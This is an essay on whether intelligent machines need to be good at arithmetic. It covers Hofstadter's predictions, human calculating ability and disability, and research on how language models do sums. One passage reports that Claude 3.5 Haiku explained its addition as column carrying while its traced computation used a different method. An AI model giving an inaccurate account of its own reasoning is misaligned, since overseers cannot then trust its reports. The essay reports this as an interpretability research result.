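Human slowness may also have more to do with evolution than with intelligence. SciTechDaily quotes Zheng and Meister as writing that our ancestors chose an ecological niche "where the world is slow enough to make survival possible", and that even 10 bits per second is more than people need most of the time. Until recently, almost nobody's survival depended on fast arithmetic with large numbers, so natural selection didn't favor it, though a machine's designers may have strong reasons to want it.

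Part of Hofstadter's case survives this objection. People are general intelligences that run on very busy machinery and are still slow at sums, so the combination is possible, whatever its cause. But Hofstadter also predicted that a thinking machine may well be slow for reasons similar to ours. If our reasons are accidents of evolution, people are no guide to what an artificial mind would be like, and his prediction has to rest on his argument about the concept of "2".

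That is weak support, because a concept's associations can be available without being active. Few people think about dominoes when they add 2 and 2, and adults answer almost immediately despite everything they associate with the number. They slow down on long sums, but working memory is a more likely cause than these associations. Hofstadter also grants that a rich concept could include the binary digits. If a mind's concept of 2 includes the chip's representation of it, the mind has at least the beginnings of a way to use the chip's adder.

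### Opening the substrate to the mind

The premise that a level can use only the operations open to it is hard to dispute, but designers can choose those operations. Programmers gave the spreadsheet direct access to the processor, and they could presumably do the same for a thinking program. When the program needed the sum of two numbers, the processor would add them and the answer would appear in its thoughts.

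Hofstadter anticipated this and warned that an intelligent program mustn't have access to the circuits that do its thinking, or it would scramble itself. That seems right for an emulated person, who could do a lot of damage by writing numbers into their own simulated neurons. But the warning applies only to the operations that make up the mind. Those operations don't use all of the hardware's capacity, and a spare adder on the same chip could do sums for the mind without disturbing its neurons. Hofstadter also answered that a program with built-in arithmetic would be like a person with a pocket calculator, which raises separate questions about what belongs to the mind.

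If a mind closely resembles a human one, connecting it to an adder might improve its accuracy more than its speed. *Thinking Slowly*, Caltech's account of Zheng and Meister's work, reports that a direct link between a brain and a computer would probably still carry only about 10 bits per second, because the limit is in the brain rather than the fingers. If so, an emulated person connected directly to an adder would get Turing's sum right, but would take around five seconds to send the numbers and receive the answer. A mind with a different design needn't have this bottleneck.

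The program might also give itself access to the computer's arithmetic. Turing thought that machines would soon help to write their own programs and would modify them after observing the results of their behaviour. A programmer can write an adding routine in a minute, so a program that understood computers as well as a programmer does, and had permission to change its own code, could write one and attach it.

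But access to the code would not be enough. An emulated person who opened the file containing their own brain would find data on roughly a hundred billion neurons, with no labels showing which ones do arithmetic. Turing noted that the teacher of a learning machine will often know very little about what is going on inside it, and the machine could easily know just as little. It would be more sensible to leave the neurons alone and write a separate arithmetic routine, which a biological programmer with a laptop can also do. The emulated person would have a more convenient connection to the routine, and perhaps a much faster one.

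In these cases, a designer has to build a route to the adder, a developer has to provide enough practice, or the program has to understand its situation well enough to write the routine. The engineering claim fails because a mind does not get exact arithmetic merely by running on a chip that has it. But the missing steps look small, at least for minds whose designers understand how those minds represent numbers, and Hofstadter's premises give no reason to doubt the forecast that somebody will take them.

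### The chess prediction

The same list in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* contains a prediction that failed. Hofstadter thought that a program might one day beat everyone at chess, but only if it was generally intelligent. He thought such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match of six games. It won largely by examining huge numbers of possible continuations, and it could do nothing but play chess. Hofstadter had thought that chess called for a general ability to perceive patterns and handle concepts. This was reasonable, because strong human players recognise a position as a familiar kind and so know what sort of plan it needs. But the evidence was about how people play, and a machine could play in another way. Hofstadter later compared this to flying without flapping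 one's wings, and in 2014 he told a group of Google engineers that he had been completely wrong about chess.

Hofstadter expected a machine with superhuman skill at chess to have general intelligence, but he did not think general intelligence implied superhuman skill at arithmetic. Deep Blue supports Chollet's warning about the first inference and is, if anything, another example of a machine having one ability without the other. It does not weaken the argument from levels, but it counts against Hofstadter's expectation that a thinking machine would be slow at sums "for similar reasons" to people. He had seen how people play chess and assumed that a machine would have to play the same way to do as well. He made the same assumption about arithmetic when he pictured a program slowed down by its concept of "2".

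Hofstadter has since changed his mind about something larger. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he expected intelligence to depend on loops in which a system's higher levels represent and act on the system itself. In an interview in 2023 he said he had never imagined that deep thinking could come out of a network whose signals travel in only one direction, as they do when a language model computes its next token. He wondered whether the human mind was less complex than he had believed when he wrote the book. (Some researchers reply that there is a loop after all, since each new token becomes part of what the model reads next.)

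This revises his view of what the concept level needs to be like, but his argument about arithmetic does not need the loops. It requires only that thinking consist of patterns spread over a great many small operations, with no route from the thought of a number to the circuit that could add it. Neural networks seem to fit that description at least as well as the programs he had in mind in 1979.

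## Do intelligence and skill at sums go together in people?

People who reason well tend to be better than average at sums. But some plainly intelligent people are hopeless at arithmetic, which would be impossible if fast calculation were part of what intelligence means. Other people calculate brilliantly without being exceptional at anything else.

### Intelligence without calculation

Developmental dyscalculia is a lasting difficulty with numbers that begins in childhood and is not explained by low intelligence or poor teaching. Most estimates are that 3 to 7 per cent of people have it. An adult with dyscalculia may add 8 and 6 on their fingers and still do well in a job that involves few numbers.

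In 2004 the psychologists Karin Landerl, Anna Bevan and Brian Butterworth tested 31 eight- and nine-year-olds who had trouble with arithmetic, reading or both, and compared them with other children. Those whose only difficulty was arithmetic had normal or better scores for intelligence, vocabulary and working memory, but did badly even on very basic number tasks. The groups were small, and studies like this tend to pick children of normal intelligence to rule out low intelligence as the cause. They can therefore show that some children of normal intelligence are bad at arithmetic, but not how common this is.

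Adults can also lose arithmetic through brain injury. In 1982 the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington described a doctor who had bleeding towards the back of the left side of his brain. He still understood addition and multiplication and could estimate sensibly, but he could no longer reliably recall simple sums. He might say that 5 + 7 was roughly 13. Lisa Cipolotti, Butterworth and Gianfranco Denes reported a more extreme case in 1991. Their patient had kept the accounts of her family's hotel until a stroke left her unable to deal with any number above four, although she could still talk and reason fairly normally.

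These are single patients, and both had done ordinary arithmetic for decades. Their cases show that an adult can keep most of their intelligence after losing arithmetic, but not that anyone could have become intelligent without it. People who never learned to count provide better evidence on that second question.

### People without number words

*Numerical Cognition Without Words* (Gordon, 2004) reports tests of seven Pirahã, a group of hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon who then numbered fewer than 200. In most of the tasks, Gordon laid out objects on his side of a stick, and the participant tried to put the same number of batteries on the other side. Participants were fairly accurate with two or three objects. With more, they got about three-quarters right in the easiest version, and their accuracy fell to zero for the largest sets in some of the harder ones. In another task, Gordon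 put nuts into a can and took them out one by one, and participants often could not tell whether any were left.

They were estimating, and their average answer was close to the right number. The spread of their answers was about 15% of that number, so for eight objects they were typically off by one or so. Gordon notes that college students estimate about equally well.

Gordon had translated two Pirahã words as roughly "one" and "two". Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, found that even these rough translations were too precise. The supposed word for "one" seems to mean something like "few". They showed speakers spools of thread and asked how many there were. When the number of spools increased from one to ten, all six speakers used the word for a single spool. When it decreased from ten to one, speakers used the same word for as many as six spools.

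Frank and colleagues then repeated the matching tasks with 14 adults, most of those in one village. They used balloons to match the spools, and nine of them also did the last task.

| Where the spools were | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In an even row beside the balloons | 54 of 56 |
| In an uneven row beside the balloons | 50 of 56 |
| In a row pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a row that the experimenter then hid | 24 of 56 |
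| Dropped one by one into a cup | 12 of 36 |

The participants did almost perfectly when they could put one balloon next to each spool, so they understood that the numbers had to match exactly. Gordon's participants may have done worse on the easy tasks because his batteries rolled about. Frank's participants had trouble when they had to remember an exact number from one place or moment to another. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words are a technology, like writing, that people invented to keep track of quantities.

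The result also holds for speakers of Mundurukú, which has no number words above five. In *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004), Pica, Lemer and colleagues found that these speakers could compare and add large quantities approximately, but failed at exact sums with numbers above four or five.

Neither Pirahã study included a test of general intelligence, but Gordon calls the group's hunting, spatial and linguistic skills remarkable. The Pirahã also have little use for exact numbers. The linguist Daniel Everett, who lived with them for years, explains in Scientific American's *Don't Count on It* that nobody works out how many more people a canoe can hold, but they say something when it is so full that it might sink.

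So intelligent people do not develop exact arithmetic automatically. They need practice and number words or some substitute, and a culture that has no use for number words may never invent them. But a Pirahã child who grew up with number words would presumably learn to add like anyone else, so this doesn't show that an intelligent mind could be incapable of learning arithmetic. The brain injuries are better evidence for that.

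A defender of the conceptual claim could reply that, on Legg and Hutter's definition, all these people would be slightly more intelligent if they could do arithmetic. Even so, a machine could be as intelligent as they are without being able to do arithmetic.

### Great calculators

Some people are also very good at sums without having exceptional general ability, though this is harder to establish from old cases. In *Psychologie des grands calculateurs et joueurs d'échecs* (1894), Binet studied two stage performers, Jacques Inaudi and Pericles Diamandi. Inaudi had herded sheep as a boy and had little schooling. Tredoux (2022) notes that Diamandi pictured the figures and Inaudi did not, so they reached a similar skill by different methods. Binet also gave multiplication problems to experienced cashiers from a Paris department store, and the best of them was faster than either performer with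 three- and four-digit numbers. Tredoux also describes a boy who could find the cube roots of seven-figure numbers in his head. The scientists who examined him decided that he was no better at arithmetic than an able bank clerk, once they allowed for the time he saved by not writing anything down.

Binet could not measure how far his calculators' general ability differed from other people's, because intelligence tests did not exist yet. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had them when he tested Shakuntala Devi, an Indian performer, in 1988. Devi had multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds in 1980. In 1977 she had found the 23rd root of a 201-digit number in 50 seconds. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that this was faster than a powerful Univac computer, although sceptics said the computer would have won with proper programming.

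*Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* (Myers, Carey and Szűcs, 2017) describes Jensen's tests of Devi. She did a set of abstract visual puzzles, repeated lists of digits forwards and backwards, and completed five tasks that measured her speed. In one speed task she pressed a button as soon as a light came on, and in another she decided whether a digit had appeared in a list she had just seen. Jensen compared her results with those of many other people who took the same tests in his laboratory, and found nothing exceptional in her general abilities.

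Warne (2026), in *Who Was Shakuntala Devi?*, agrees that her reaction times were ordinary but says that her memory for digits was superior, which Jensen attributed to her knowledge of numbers. He also stresses that she never took a full intelligence test (he is chief scientist at a company that sells one). Devi was in her late fifties when she was tested and may have been quicker when she was young. She also wrote popular books and worked as an astrologer, so she was certainly not unintelligent. Her case suggests that someone can be among the best calculators in the world with fairly ordinary general abilities.

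The two abilities differ more sharply in savants. A savant has one outstanding skill alongside a disability that affects many other abilities. One common skill is calendar calculation, which means naming the weekday of a given date. Hermelin and O'Connor (1990) write that skilled calculators range from people with severe intellectual disabilities to the intellectually brilliant. In their earlier experiments, calendar calculators with below-average IQs used rules they could not put into words.

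The calendar follows regular patterns. A year of 365 days is 52 weeks and one day, so a date usually moves forward one weekday each year, or two when a leap day falls in between. The pattern normally repeats every 28 years, and always after 400, because 400 years contain exactly 20,871 weeks. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* suggests that savants find these regularities through an obsessive interest in calendars. It also notes that two distinguished mathematicians, A. C. Aitken and John Conway, had the same skill. Presumably few other people have it because few want to spend the time learning it.

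Another savant with a low IQ could recognise prime numbers, which only 1 and the number itself divide exactly. According to *A specific calculating ability* (1998), Hermelin and O'Connor had proposed that he used a method from ancient Greece, dividing a number by each prime up to its square root and looking for a remainder. For 317, those primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. The 1998 experiments tested this proposal by comparing his response times with those of someone good at calculation. If the proposal is right, he was doing arithmetic and not just remembering a list of primes.

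Some great calculators have other exceptional abilities. *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition* describes a German champion, G.M., who has two doctorates and a master's degree in computer science. His scores for reasoning and mental speed were above the 99.9th percentile, from which the researchers extrapolated an IQ above 160. George Bidder, who toured England as a calculating prodigy at nine, became a first-rate civil engineer, according to The New York Review of Books.

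These cases show that a person can be a great calculator without being highly intelligent. They cannot show how common this is, because each case describes one person, and researchers tend to study people because they are unusual.

### How expert calculators do it

The evidence suggests that prodigies rely on facts, methods and memory that they build up over years of practice. They do not seem to have found a way to use the speed of their own neurons, which Hofstadter thought nobody could do.

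The Dutch calculator Wim Klein knew the first 32 powers of 2 and the first 20 powers of 3 by heart, among much else, according to Dead Reckonings' *Lightning Calculators III* (2008). Warne quotes Jensen's conclusion that Devi's skill depended largely on retrieving "a wealth of declarative and procedural information" from long-term memory, meaning facts and methods she could use without effort. Jensen thought that, at her level, the motivation to keep practising probably mattered more than general intelligence.

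One of the problems that Jensen gave Devi shows how much such knowledge helps. He asked for the cube root of 61,629,875, which is a whole number. The root must end in 5, because only numbers ending in 5 have cubes ending in 5. Anyone who knows that 400³ is 64,000,000 can see that the root is a little below 400, which suggests 395. The next candidate down, 385, is too small, since its cube is about 57 million. Devi may have used another method, but this one takes far less calculation than the problem appears to need.

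Shortcuts help with multiplication too. Zerah Colburn, an American prodigy who once competed against Bidder, explained to a duke how he had multiplied 21,734 by 543. According to The New York Review of Books, he saw that 543 is 3 × 181, so he multiplied by 3 to get 65,202 and then by 181 to get 11,801,562.

Long calculations also put a heavy load on memory. Hunter (1962) recorded an expert working out 1 ÷ 57 as a decimal. The expert paused for three seconds, then gave 0.0175438 and a final 6. When Hunter asked why he had stopped, he said that he was tired and had rounded 59 to 6. He evidently still had the calculation in mind and could continue it.

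Researchers looked for this use of memory in Rüdiger Gamm, a German who can calculate ninth powers and fifth roots in his head. They used positron emission tomography, which measures blood flow, to compare his brain with those of non-experts during mental arithmetic. Gamm and the non-experts all used areas linked to visual thinking, but Gamm also used parts of the right frontal lobe and areas deep in the temporal lobes that help to store and recall events. The researchers concluded that he could move intermediate results into long-term memory and retrieve them quickly, rather than simply making normal processes work harder. The non-experts had to hold these results in short-term memory.

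According to AuntMinnie, a news site for radiologists, Gamm showed no aptitude for mathematics until he was 20, when he began training four hours a day because he wanted to enter a television contest.

The scans cannot show whether practice changed how Gamm's brain worked or whether an unusual brain let him benefit from practice. The findings also may not apply to other experts. Myers and colleagues describe a later study of another prodigy, whose brain activity resembled that of 11 ordinary people, but that study used only one- and two-digit numbers, which may have been too easy to need special methods. Two calendar calculators compared with each other used noticeably different brain areas.

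People can also train themselves to calculate on an imaginary abacus. *Neural Plasticity following Abacus Training in Humans* reviews brain scans showing that patterns of blood flow during mental calculation differ between experts in this technique and untrained people. An expert at mental calculation may therefore use remembered sounds, pictures or beads, but each method works at the concept level and takes years to learn.

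### Why people's test scores rise together

Although intelligence and skill at sums can occur completely separately, they usually go together, at least to some extent, which is one good reason people expect to find them together. Myers and colleagues describe a study of 190 secondary-school students, grouped by general ability and by achievement in mathematics. Scores on a timed test of simple arithmetic were associated with both, and students who were strong in both did best.

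The pattern extends beyond arithmetic. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Researchers have since found that scores on almost every kind of mental test correlate positively with one another, though some of the correlations are weak.

The general factor, g, summarises this pattern. Researchers give many tests to many people and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. They then find the single quantity that best accounts for these correlations. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with g. If g were the only thing that two tests had in common, the correlation between them would equal the product of their loadings:

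correlation between tests A and B = loading of A × loading of B

Tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems have some of the highest loadings, often around 0.7 or 0.8. Number facility, meaning speed and accuracy at simple sums, often has a loading nearer 0.5, although these figures depend on the tests and the people taking them. Arithmetic word problems tend to have higher loadings than bare sums, presumably because the solver has to work out what to calculate.

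With loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, the correlation between reasoning and simple sums would be 0.4, so either score would predict 16% (0.4 squared) of the variation in the other. Knowing how well a person reasons therefore slightly improves a guess about their arithmetic, but the guess will often be wrong. Dyscalculia and calculating prodigies are extreme cases of the remaining variation.

### Would machines have the same pattern?

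A correlation among people does not directly apply to machines. People with long arms tend to have long legs because the same genes and diet affect the growth of both, but a crane with a long arm need not have long legs. Human minds also share a design, and g describes how people with that design differ. A pocket calculator doesn't fit the human pattern, but that doesn't weaken the correlations among people.

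g also doesn't show what intelligence requires. It is derived from correlations between test scores, and only things that vary can correlate. Everyone who takes an intelligence test has a working heart, so hearts play no part in g, although nobody could take the test without one. Similarly, an ability could be essential to human thought but contribute nothing to g because everyone has the same amount of it. An ability could also correlate strongly with g without being essential, because whatever improves the rest of the mind improves it too.

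Whether machines would show a similar pattern depends partly on what causes it in people, which psychologists disagree about. Spearman thought that g reflected a common cause, which he compared to mental energy. Later researchers have suggested that the cause is the speed or efficiency of the brain as a whole. If something similar held for machines, increasing one shared resource, such as the size of a neural network, would improve most abilities together. Arithmetic would improve too if it used that resource, but not if a separate circuit did the adding.

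Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, that abilities support one another as they grow. A child who reads well learns more words, which helps with reasoning, and better reasoning helps with reading. Abilities that start out unrelated can become correlated this way without a common cause. A machine that learned many skills together might develop the same pattern, because its language skills would help it follow explanations of arithmetic. But skills that engineers installed ready-made would not have developed alongside the others, so there would be no reason for them to match.

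A third possibility is that different tests use some of the same mental processes. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores could be positively correlated even if the mind consisted of many independent parts, provided each test drew on a large sample of them. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revived the idea a century later and gave a central role to processes for controlling attention and holding information in mind. On this view, two of a machine's abilities would improve together to the extent that they used the same components. Long multiplication done step by step would share components with other careful reasoning, but a sum sent to a separate adder would share almost none.

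The correlations in people cannot show which of these explanations is right, because all of them predict that test scores will rise together. All of them also imply that a machine's arithmetic should keep pace with its other abilities only if the machine learns or performs them in similar ways. Whether the test scores of existing AI systems have their own general factor is a separate question, which researchers have to answer by testing those systems.

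### Does a person need to calculate?

Someone might accept all this about test scores and still feel that a machine that couldn't add would not really be *someone*. Dennett (1976), in *Conditions of Personhood*, examines six conditions that philosophers had proposed for being a person, and thinks that each is necessary on some interpretation:

1. A person is rational.
2. Others can attribute mental states, such as beliefs and desires, to a person.
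3. Others treat the person as having such a mind, and this treatment is part of what makes them a person.
4. A person can return this treatment, by having beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others.
5. A person can communicate in language.
6. A person is conscious in some special way, such as being self-conscious.

The list of conditions includes neither fast arithmetic nor the ability to copy oneself. Dennett's account of how the conditions depend on each other shows that neither ability is implicit in any of them.

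The first three conditions go together and are easy to meet. Dennett calls anything whose behaviour people can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it an "intentional system". He counts a chess computer and even a potted ivy that grows towards the light as intentional systems, so being one is not enough to be a person. The fourth condition rules out the ivy because it requires attitudes such as wanting someone else to believe something, as a person does when trying to deceive.

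Language requires another layer. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, Dennett argues that a speaker who means something intends the listener to recognise what the speaker is trying to do. If a father leaves the pieces of a broken plate where his wife will see them, she may learn that their daughter broke it. But he hasn't told her so, because his plan works even if she never realises he had one.

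The last condition builds on language because it involves asking oneself for reasons and arguing oneself out of plans, as speakers do with each other. Dennett connects this with Harry Frankfurt's idea that persons care which of their desires they act on. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. None of this requires exact arithmetic or more than one copy of the person.

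Of Dennett's six conditions, rationality is the most likely to require arithmetic indirectly, since a perfectly rational being would presumably never believe that 5 + 7 is 13. But Dennett treats perfect rationality as an ideal that nobody reaches. He also denies that the six conditions are sufficient, because they would exclude everyone if interpreted strictly, and any threshold below perfection would be arbitrary. A person who gets sums wrong falls short of the ideal, as everyone does.

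Calculation comes up once in the essay, when Dennett discusses John Rawls's theory of justice. In that theory, idealised people calculate which principles would serve their interests, given what everyone else wants. Calculating here means weighing up what other people will do, and Dennett adds that a just society doesn't depend on anyone consciously doing it.

Goodman (1986), in *The Moral and Metaphysical Aspects of Personhood*, discusses a similar list that adds self-motivated activity and free will, and also omits arithmetic and copying. These lists are weak evidence about intelligence, because a machine might be generally intelligent without being a person. But they suggest that when people picture a thinking machine as someone they could talk to and argue with, its speed at sums has nothing to do with why they see it as a person.

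## How do language models do arithmetic, and how well?

A language model learns arithmetic from examples, as people do, but it runs on chips that do little except arithmetic. Researchers can therefore use it to directly test the engineering claim, and Hofstadter's guess that a thinking machine might be slow at sums and make mistakes. They can count a model's mistakes and, to some extent, look inside it to see how it reaches an answer. A fair test excludes calculators and other programs, because they would do the sum for the model.

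### Why exact multiplications can give a wrong sum

When a user asks a model for 347 + 658, software turns each number into one or more tokens and looks up a long list of numbers for each token. In GPT-J, a small model that researchers often study, each list has 4,096 entries, all set by training. The chip multiplies these lists by the model's weights, layer after layer, and finishes with a score for every token the model could write next, without ever sending 347 and 658 themselves to its adder.

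A well-trained model gives the right answer the highest score, but a poorly trained one may give a wrong answer the highest score even when the chip computes every score correctly. Turing called this kind of mistake an error of conclusion, rather than an error of functioning. Many chatbots also choose each token at random, weighted by its probability, so one that gives the right answer a probability of 98% will get the sum wrong about one time in fifty.

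The method also takes a lot of computation. A model with 49 billion active weights (the weights it uses for each token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total) performs about 2 × 49 billion operations per token, or roughly 10¹¹, because each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Adding 347 and 658 directly takes about fifty logic gates, since each number fits into ten binary digits and a standard adder uses about five gates per binary digit. The model therefore performs about two billion times as many operations for a single token, and each is far more complicated than switching one gate.

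These operations compute which token is likely to come next. The model does the same amount of work whether that token belongs to a sum or a poem, so the operations don't make the sum more precise. The model gets a sum right only to the extent that training has made the right answer likely.

### Carries, tokens and layers

People adding on paper start at the right. For 347 + 658, they add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then 4 + 5 + 1 is 10, so they write 0 and carry 1, and 3 + 6 + 1 is 10, which gives 1005. A language model normally writes its answer from left to right, so it has to take account of the last digits before it writes the first one. Here, the first 1 in the answer depends on a chain of carries that begins in the last column. If the second number were 652, the last digits would add up to only 9, nothing would carry, and the answer would be 999.

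Tokens can make arithmetic harder. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-rithmetic* that GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, leaving any remainder at the end. In 347 + 658 = 1005, the numbers being added are one token each, but the answer is split into "100" and "5". The model must get that final 5 from the 7 and the 8, which are the last digits of three-digit tokens. Commas avoid this problem by grouping digits from the right. Without commas, 1234567 is split into 123, 456 and 7, whereas the last group in 1,234,567 is 567, which lines up with the hundreds, tens and units of any other number written with commas.

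Bie and colleagues at Google asked several models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. GPT-5, which groups digits in threes, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that no shorter token was left over. Many of its mistakes were misalignments, in which the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left will start writing 5679006. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 also groups digits in threes, and its misalignments were most often by three places. Google's Gemini models read one digit at a time and usually slipped by one place. But the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignments overall, so longer tokens may help in some ways and hurt in others.

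A model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token. GPT-J, for example, runs through its 28 layers once, in order, for every token. A person can spend longer on a harder problem, but a model that has to answer immediately uses the same layers for 3 × 4 as for 3847 × 9216. If a calculation needs more consecutive steps than the layers can carry out, the model can get it right only by some shortcut.

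Multiplication reaches this limit sooner than addition. Adding two four-digit numbers involves four columns, while multiplying them by the school method takes 16 single-digit products, followed by additions. For eight-digit numbers, the counts rise to eight columns and 64 products.

Writing out its reasoning lets a model work through the columns from right to left, so that it has each carry before it needs it. Each token it writes also gives it another pass through all its layers, and so more computation to use on the problem. But the model still has to get the intermediate results right, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out.

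### How small errors add up

A calculation with many steps can go wrong even if each step is very reliable. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400 products of single digits. If a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 400 are right is:

0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

So it would fail about a third of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other lengths and other levels of reliability.

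| Digits in each number | Single-digit products | All right at 99% per step | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 85% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 64 | 53% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 15 | 225 | 10% | 80% | 98% |
| 20 | 400 | 2% | 67% | 96% |

These figures don't include the additions that follow the products, which would make success less likely, or any checking, which would make it more likely. They apply equally to a person working with pencil and paper.

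Real models make some errors in roughly this way. Bie and colleagues studied what they call close carries, columns that add up to exactly 9 or 10. Models sometimes fail to tell a column that just carries from one that just falls short, for example by starting the answer to 11 + 19 with a 2 instead of a 3. About a fifth of the columns in random additions are close carries. If a model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, it will get a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 74% when p is 2% and n is 15.

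To test this formula, the researchers gave models additions with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and recorded how many carries each model got right before its first mistake. The formula closely predicted the results for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model. It fitted other models less well, and several were more reliable than predicted at the last close carry. Close carries and misalignments together accounted for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's.

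People also forget carries, as Turing's witness did. But they would rarely shift a number by three places when adding on paper, and never because of how software had divided up the digits.

### What researchers have found inside models

The mistakes suggest that models do something like column addition, but researchers who examined how models compute short sums internally found a quite different method.

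In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 when it answers immediately. They looked for patterns of activity in the network that respond to recognisable things, such as a number ending in 9. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer, with patterns for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activating a pattern for a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits and something like a memorised table to find that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

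When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The trace showed no such procedure. The model's explanation can differ from its computation because it acquired the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain addition, while training adjusted its weights in whatever way produced correct sums. Some human calendar calculators can't describe their rules either, but they don't usually describe another person's method as their own.

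The pattern for "6 plus 9" also became active in text that contained no obvious sum. In one case, the model had to supply the year in a reference to volume 36 of a scientific journal, *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the pattern for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998. Unlike an adder on a chip, which is given two numbers to add, this model also does arithmetic when nobody has asked for a sum, and its arithmetic is mixed in with what it has learned about journals, tables and much else.

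In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three small models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represent each number by a position along a line, which gives its size, and an angle on each of several circles. On one circle, the angles repeat every 10 numbers, so each step is 36 degrees and numbers with the same last digit share an angle. On others, they repeat every 2, 5 or 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, or corkscrew shape, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

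The models can then add by combining angles, much as someone might add hours on a clock face. For 36 + 59, the circle of ten works like this:

1. The number 36 ends in 6, so its angle is 6 × 36 = 216 degrees.
2. The number 59 ends in 9, so its angle is 9 × 36 = 324 degrees.
3. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn and 180 degrees.
4. Since 180 ÷ 36 = 5, the answer ends in 5.

On the circle of a hundred, each step is only 3.6 degrees, and the same method gives 342 degrees, which represents 95. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on this circle that a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The smaller circles presumably help prevent this.

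To test whether the models use these angles, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave a model one sum while overwriting part of its internal state with the values their formula predicted for another. The model's output shifted towards the answer to the other sum, nearly as much as when they copied in the real internal state from that sum. This is good evidence that the helix matters for addition. They could not find the exact mechanism that combines the angles, though they suspect it uses identities from school trigonometry. The helix was also worse at explaining some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

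Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had earlier concluded, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, rather than by learning a proper method or memorising answers. In one of their examples, 226 − 68, a neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other features of the problem, and each adds a little to the scores of some possible answers. The right answer, 158, fits more of these rules than the other candidates do, so it gets the highest score.

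Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rough rules that often work. No single neuron does the subtraction, but they found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of these neurons to rules that a person can recognise.

The studies agree that models answer short sums by using several kinds of partial information at once, usually including the answer's approximate size and its last digit, rather than by working through the columns and carrying. But Kantamneni and Tegmark see a single method with distinct stages, while Nikankin and colleagues see a collection of unrelated rules. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement.

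The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that responds whenever the answer ends in 5 looks like a rough rule on its own, but like part of a clock when one studies the whole layer. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be only one of several methods that a model uses together, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic patterns are also involved. All this work covers numbers short enough to fit into one or two tokens, so it provides little evidence about how a model adds 50-digit numbers.

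### Why long multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplying longer numbers is hard enough that a model may never learn a method for it through ordinary training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied this with very small transformers, the same general type of network as today's language models. They trained a two-layer network on 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers, showing it only the questions and answers. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but only about 1% of whole answers. A 12-layer network did no better.

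The same two-layer network got every test problem right when the researchers started its training with examples that included written steps. For 12 × 34, these would be 48, then 360, then the total of 408. The researchers removed a few tokens of these steps in each round of training, until only the question and the answer remained. By then the network could do the intermediate work internally and write the answer directly.

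Under ordinary training, the network soon learned the first digit of the answer and the last two, and later the third from the end, but it never learned the four in the middle. The middle digits depend on the most information. In 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the thousands digit depends on four products of single digits, plus a carry that combines six more. Ordinary training adjusts weights in small steps, each of which has to improve the answers a little. When a network has found only some of the necessary products, finding the next one apparently improves its answers too little to keep training moving in the right direction.

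Bai and colleagues found that the successful network's first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products alongside earlier tokens, and its second layer collects the products it needs. They also trained a network to multiply without any written steps, by rewarding it for keeping track of the running total in each column. It reached 99% accuracy.

They describe the difficulty as one of long-range dependency, meaning that each digit of the answer depends on others far away in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this. Each step of long multiplication involves only two digits and a carry, all close together on the page. On this view, the difficulty comes from how the computation is laid out, not from multiplication itself. The disagreement matters to engineers who want to design better networks, but both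 sides' points are consistent with the usefulness of written steps, because a model that must answer at once lacks the intermediate results that a child doing long multiplication can look at.

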